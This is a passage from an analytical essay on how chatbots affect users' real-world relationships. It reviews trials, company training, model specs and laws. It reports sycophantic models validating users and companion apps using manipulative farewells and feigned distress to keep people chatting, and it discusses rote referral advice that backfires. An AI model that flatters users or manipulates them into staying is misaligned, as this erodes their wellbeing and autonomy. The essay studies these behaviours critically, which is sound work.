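Of these design choices, affirming users less has the best support. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in a three-week trial that people who used a sycophantic model ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. They think users were comparing the chatbot with the people they knew. Users of the neutral model felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic model. In a mediation analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

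The researchers couldn't randomly assign the gap, so the explanation is less certain than the effect. They tested a rival explanation, that the sycophantic model turned people against whoever they had quarrelled with. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the model did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

All the models in the trial had the same instructions on tone and style, so a model can affirm less without being told to be cold. However, the researchers removed all validating language from the neutral model's replies, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot could safely keep acknowledging feelings ("that sounds exhausting") and stop only judging disputes after hearing one side ("you were right to walk out").

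Anthropic has tried to make this change in Claude. Its paper *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways users pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's guidelines.

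To test newer models for sycophancy, Anthropic gave them the openings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and had them continue as if they had written the earlier replies. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed. It also tested only the replies, so the results don't show whether the improvement helped users get on better with their partners.

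Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial, which varied how much the AI sought a relationship with users. The result was less encouraging for people's social lives. Warmer models increased attachment but made no clear difference to social health over four weeks. They also shifted people's view of the AI from "tool" towards "friend" by 14 points on a 100-point scale, one of the largest effects in the trial. Companies therefore have good evidence that turning this behaviour down would make users less attached to their chatbots, but not yet that it would lead users to see more of their friends.

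Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, slightly above the level of typical 2025 models, so even a modest reduction in warmth would move models further from the peak. Users might also mind the change less than companies expect, since participants gradually came to like the colder models more.

### Bringing other people into the conversation

A model could also ask about the people in the user's life. If a man describes an argument at work, the chatbot might ask whether his wife knows about it. The question reminds him that she could help, and his answer helps show what support he has. No published trial seems to have tested this. It could backfire with someone who has nobody or is in danger from a partner, so asking "Is there anyone you'd want to know about this?" is safer than assuming that a wife or parent will be kind.

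Benchmarks that penalise follow-up questions could make chatbots less likely to ask about users' relationships, because an automated grader might not distinguish a question about the user's wife from one that only prolongs the chat.

Users' own accounts, such as that of the man who practised what to say to a friend, support having chatbots help people prepare for real conversations. The chatbot can play the other person, suggest an opening sentence or ask what the other person might be worried about. The rehearsal could replace the conversation if it leaves the user feeling that she has already talked enough. This is less likely if she ends the rehearsal by picking a time to call the other person, though nobody has tested that either.

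Writing a user's personal messages for her is riskier than helping her work out what she wants to say. Some Claude users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and felt that the words weren't their own. A chatbot could instead ask the user for her own first attempt and suggest waiting until morning before sending anything written in anger. Researchers could test this by offering the help to a random half of the users who mention an unresolved quarrel, then asking both people in each quarrel a week later whether they had spoken.

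### A referral someone can act on

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late one evening, "I've cried most nights for two months, and I don't want to bother anyone." A generic notice would read, "If you are struggling, support is available. Please contact a helpline." A more specific reply might be, "Two months is a long time to keep this to yourself. You said that when your sister rang on Sunday, you told her you were fine. She may well want to know. Could you text her tonight and ask to talk tomorrow?"

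The second reply names a person and suggests a text message as a small first step. It also responds to her worry about being a bother, which the notice does not address. If she agrees, the chatbot can help her book a doctor's appointment too, since two months of crying warrants medical attention whether or not her sister is sympathetic.

Research on planning gives some reason to expect the specific reply to work better. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 review of 94 tests found that people were more likely to reach a goal if they had decided in advance when, where and how to act. But most of them had chosen the goal themselves, and the woman may not want to tell her sister. Nobody has published a trial testing whether users follow specific referrals from a chatbot more often than generic ones.

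Suggesting that a user contact a particular person, such as a sister, shouldn't replace a helpline when the user is in immediate danger, because that person may be asleep or may not know what to do. When software on Claude.ai detects possible suicidal thoughts, it shows a banner with a helpline, a chat with a trained person and resources for the user's country. Anthropic also trains Claude to point people towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. In the company's late-2025 tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. The tests assessed only the replies, not their effect on users.

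### Memory and personality settings

Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had no discernible effect on users' social or emotional health. They gave a random half of their participants a model with this memory. People noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the other model. Memory moved their view of the AI only 3 points towards "friend", although a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce seems likely to form a stronger bond.

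Removing memory may also do little if the chatbot stays warm. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version still rated it 13 points higher for personalisation. Ibrahim and colleagues' models kept no memory between sessions, yet the sycophantic one lowered social satisfaction. But four weeks of short conversations can't rule out an effect from a chatbot storing what users confide over years.

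A chatbot's memory can help or harm a user's outside relationships. The chatbot needs memory to recall that a woman's sister phoned on Sunday. But if it stores only the woman's complaints about her sister, it may treat them as facts the next time the two sisters quarrel. As a sensible compromise, the chatbot would remember who is in the user's life and record complaints as the user's view on a particular day.

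Several companies let users choose a model's personality, such as warm and friendly or professional and robotic. Kirk and colleagues argue that this choice matters because a model's style affected attachment and the wish for AI companionship. Offering a choice helps only if people pick a style that serves them well, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' last study, most participants picked the sycophantic model after trying all three. The researchers doubt that style options will be enough and think prevention will depend mainly on changing the models. They suggest testing whether a warning about the effects, or a prompt to reflect, would change people's choices.

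### Breaks, limits and alerts

OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. A reminder may stop someone from losing track of time, but it doesn't give them anyone to see, and they may open YouTube instead. A reminder could also have little effect in a companion app if the character then pleads with the user to stay. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on farewells suggest that apps should let people leave, since manipulative replies kept them in conversations they had meant to end.

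The two-week break that Zhao and colleagues tested indirectly supports time limits, but the benefit of the break did not depend on how many hours a day people had been using AI. If the harm comes from small questions that users no longer ask each other, a two-hour daily limit would do little to reduce it. Limits may suit companion apps better. Character.AI set a two-hour daily limit for under-18s in late 2025, before ending open-ended chat for them that November.

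Alerts involve another person directly. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can alert someone the user has named. Its parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, can notify a parent if a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. An alert can reach a parent even if the teenager can't bring himself to say anything. Adam Raine, for example, wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans.

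False alarms could make alerts harmful. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 100,000 linked teenagers are in serious danger in a given month. A system that detected 90 of them and wrongly flagged one in 200 of the others would send about 590 alerts, and only about 15% would be correct. Some of the roughly 500 families alerted by mistake might still have a useful conversation, but some teenagers might conclude that nothing they type is private and move to an app without alerts. A fair test would therefore need to follow what the teenagers do afterward as well as count the crises detected.

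### Tools that put people in touch

Zhao and colleagues want assistants that actively support social interaction, and suggest more research on AI that helps people work together, find common ground or support one another. They don't recommend giving up AI permanently because they consider that impractical given its benefits.

In a 2023 study, Ashish Sharma and colleagues gave volunteers on a peer-support website AI suggestions for making their replies more empathic. The volunteers decided which suggestions to use, and a person in distress would still hear from another person. The volunteers' replies became about 20% more empathic by the researchers' measure. The study didn't check whether recipients felt less alone. Recipients may also value a message less if they learn that AI helped write it.

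An assistant that suggests people the user could ask could address the loss of small favours, which changing the chatbot's warmth would not. If a woman asks for a recipe like her mother's, the assistant could give her one and mention that her mother might know what is missing. This would become irritating with every recipe. It might work best when the user has already mentioned someone who would be pleased to be asked.

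### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the heading "Respect real-world ties", the October 2025 version requires the assistant to support users' connection to the wider world, even if they see the assistant as a companion. The assistant must not take part in a relationship that undermines someone's capacity or desire for human relationships. It also must not increase emotional closeness on its own initiative, for example by flirting.

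The document gives examples of good and bad replies. If a user wants to stop talking to all his friends because they never understand him, the assistant should sympathise but suggest that he tell them how he feels or talk to someone else he trusts. It should not agree that people let you down and invite him to rely on the assistant instead. If a user says she is lonely tonight, the approved reply offers to talk and asks what would help most. That reply doesn't mention another person, so a model can follow the rule in that conversation without referring her to anyone else.

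The rule has the highest level of authority, "root". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor developers who build on its models can override such rules. The developer of a companion app that runs on an OpenAI model therefore shouldn't be able to instruct the model to discourage a user from seeing friends. OpenAI also says it will not optimise replies for time spent on ChatGPT that doesn't benefit the user. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenagers, which include encouraging offline relationships and the use of trusted resources.

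The main rule is hard to follow because it concerns an effect that the model usually can't detect. A warm conversation might make one person more willing to meet friends and another more inclined to stay in. The model can avoid claiming to understand a user better than her friends do, but it can't detect from one chat whether she is losing interest in seeing them.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The 596 prompts cover 225 points, fewer than three for each. Even if the rule on real-world ties contains four of these points, only about eleven prompts would test it, and one failure would change its score by 9 percentage points. The prompts are also short and simple, unlike the months of conversation in the lawsuits.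 GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses and also received the highest score.

OpenAI's separate test for emotional reliance is stronger evidence of how the model responds to such reliance than the overall score. The Decoder reports that compliance on that test rose from 50% to 97% with the October 2025 update to GPT-5.

According to the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should not encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, a programmer may be happy to have Claude do a task he never learns to do himself, but a student who wants to learn that task would not be. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

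Anthropic uses the constitution in training, including to generate practice conversations and rank possible replies, but warns that Claude may not always follow it. The company says it has begun to monitor in its system cards whether Claude is honest and preserves users' autonomy. Its published tests on sycophancy and suicide address related behavior, but they don't measure how often Claude supports a user's other relationships.

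Both companies' guidance on relationships is mainly about emotional bonds and distress. Neither addresses the everyday questions that most people bring to an assistant, although Zhao and colleagues' trial suggests that these may cause much of the lost contact.

### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly focused on crises and on reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. The table separates duties that apply in a crisis from those that could affect relationships more generally.

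| Law or proposal | Date | Crisis duties | Duties that bear on relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law article 47 | Took effect 5 November 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | Remind users at least every three hours that the companion isn't human |
| California, SB 243 | Took effect 1 January 2026 | Keep and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm, with referrals | Remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to AI |
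| China, draft measures on human-like AI services | Published 27 December 2025 | Have a person take over and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Don't aim to replace social contact or induce dependence; remind users after two hours; let them leave easily |
| Washington State, House Bill 2225 | Introduced January 2026 | Keep a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Don't use manipulative techniques to prolong minors' emotional bonds |

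The descriptions of the Chinese measures and the Washington bill follow the texts as first published, and the final versions may differ.

New York's attorney general enforces the state's law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count may be a poor measure of how well a company responds to users in crisis, because the company could raise it by showing the same notice to everyone.

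An earlier version of SB 243 would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people coming back, but lawmakers removed that restriction before the bill passed. Of the remaining duties, the break reminder comes closest to protecting relationships, but it is untested and applies only to users the company knows are minors. Neither the California nor the New York law requires chatbots to encourage contact with friends or directly prohibits them from discouraging it.

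The Chinese draft addresses displacement most directly, by prohibiting companies from designing products with the goal of replacing social interaction. But a company's goal is hard to prove, and its product could replace users' friends even if the company never intended that. The Washington bill's approach for minors is easier to test, because its examples of manipulation include a chatbot that feigns distress when a user wants to leave, which an inspector could check for in a transcript.

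The definitions also affect which products the laws cover. New York's describes a system that remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. California's covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, but excludes some business and customer-service tools. A general-purpose assistant could fall under either, depending on how it behaves and how courts read the wording. Awkwardly, an assistant designed to ask how the user is feeling and whether a friend knows about it might look more like a companion under New York's definition.

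### Objections

Many users prefer a chatbot that affirms them, so a company that makes its chatbot less affirming may lose them to a competitor. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, which it trained to push back more. It found that this could feel excessive to users and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. When Anthropic had both models continue older conversations that might already have been sycophantic, Haiku changed course appropriately in 37% of them and Opus in 10%.

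People's preferences deserve some weight, although a choice made after three turns may not last. Companies can't assume that users will tire of affirmation, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic model over three weeks. But the preference for affirmation isn't universal, since 45.4% chose the neutral or challenging model. A company could make the neutral style the default and keep its sympathetic tone, which would lose fewer users than a cold model.

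People with nobody else have more to lose from a colder chatbot. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users objected that the newer GPT-5.2 discouraged the kind of bond they had formed with GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o daily, which it estimates could be about 100,000 people. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Such posts show that a change can hurt users, but not how many of them were isolated or how they fared afterwards.

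In Kirk and colleagues' trial, goodbyes upset users of the coldest model most often, which gives companies a reason to be careful. Isolated users who feel rebuffed might also move to an app with fewer safeguards. If a stricter model led 5 of every 100 isolated users to contact someone, but 10 to switch to an app that discouraged contact, a study of those who stayed would count only the 5. Companies should therefore track what happens to people who leave, and introduce changes gradually when users are strongly attached.

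Someone who has finally admitted to being unhappy may take repeated advice to "please speak to a professional" as another rejection. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites always recommending professional help on emotional topics as an example of a rule that can backfire. Anthropic's constitution explains that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might learn to protect itself instead of meeting the person's needs. Some people have also told Claude that they came to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so repeating the advice doesn't help them.

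A chatbot can avoid some of this by listening first, explaining why it suggests a particular person, and continuing the conversation afterwards. If the user says no, it can ask what makes talking to that person difficult and return to the subject only when something changes. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they want to vent, as long as there are no signs of risk. This respects their wishes, but it relies on Claude noticing the risk, and some people hide suicidal thoughts even from a therapist.

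Finally, adults are entitled to choose their own company. Someone who has had enough of dating or finds groups exhausting may be content with a chatbot, and it isn't obvious that OpenAI should overrule that choice. In OpenAI's own example, which is fairly tolerant, the approved reply to a user with romantic feelings for the assistant is that this is okay provided it doesn't harm real-life relationships or lead to withdrawal from what matters in life. But users can't switch off the underlying rule, even if they have thought carefully about withdrawing and still want to.

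The rule limits what OpenAI's model does, and users remain free to see nobody. But OpenAI says it imposes rules users can't override only when necessary, mostly to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm or illegal acts. The evidence that a warm chatbot damages relationships is much weaker than the evidence for those harms, and the average effects in trials are small. The case for a firm rule is stronger for children, who are less able to judge the long-term harm, and for tactics such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which work against their decision to leave. If an adult knows what the chatbot is and wants its company, it is easier to justify having the chatbot mention that other people might help than having it refuse to be good company.
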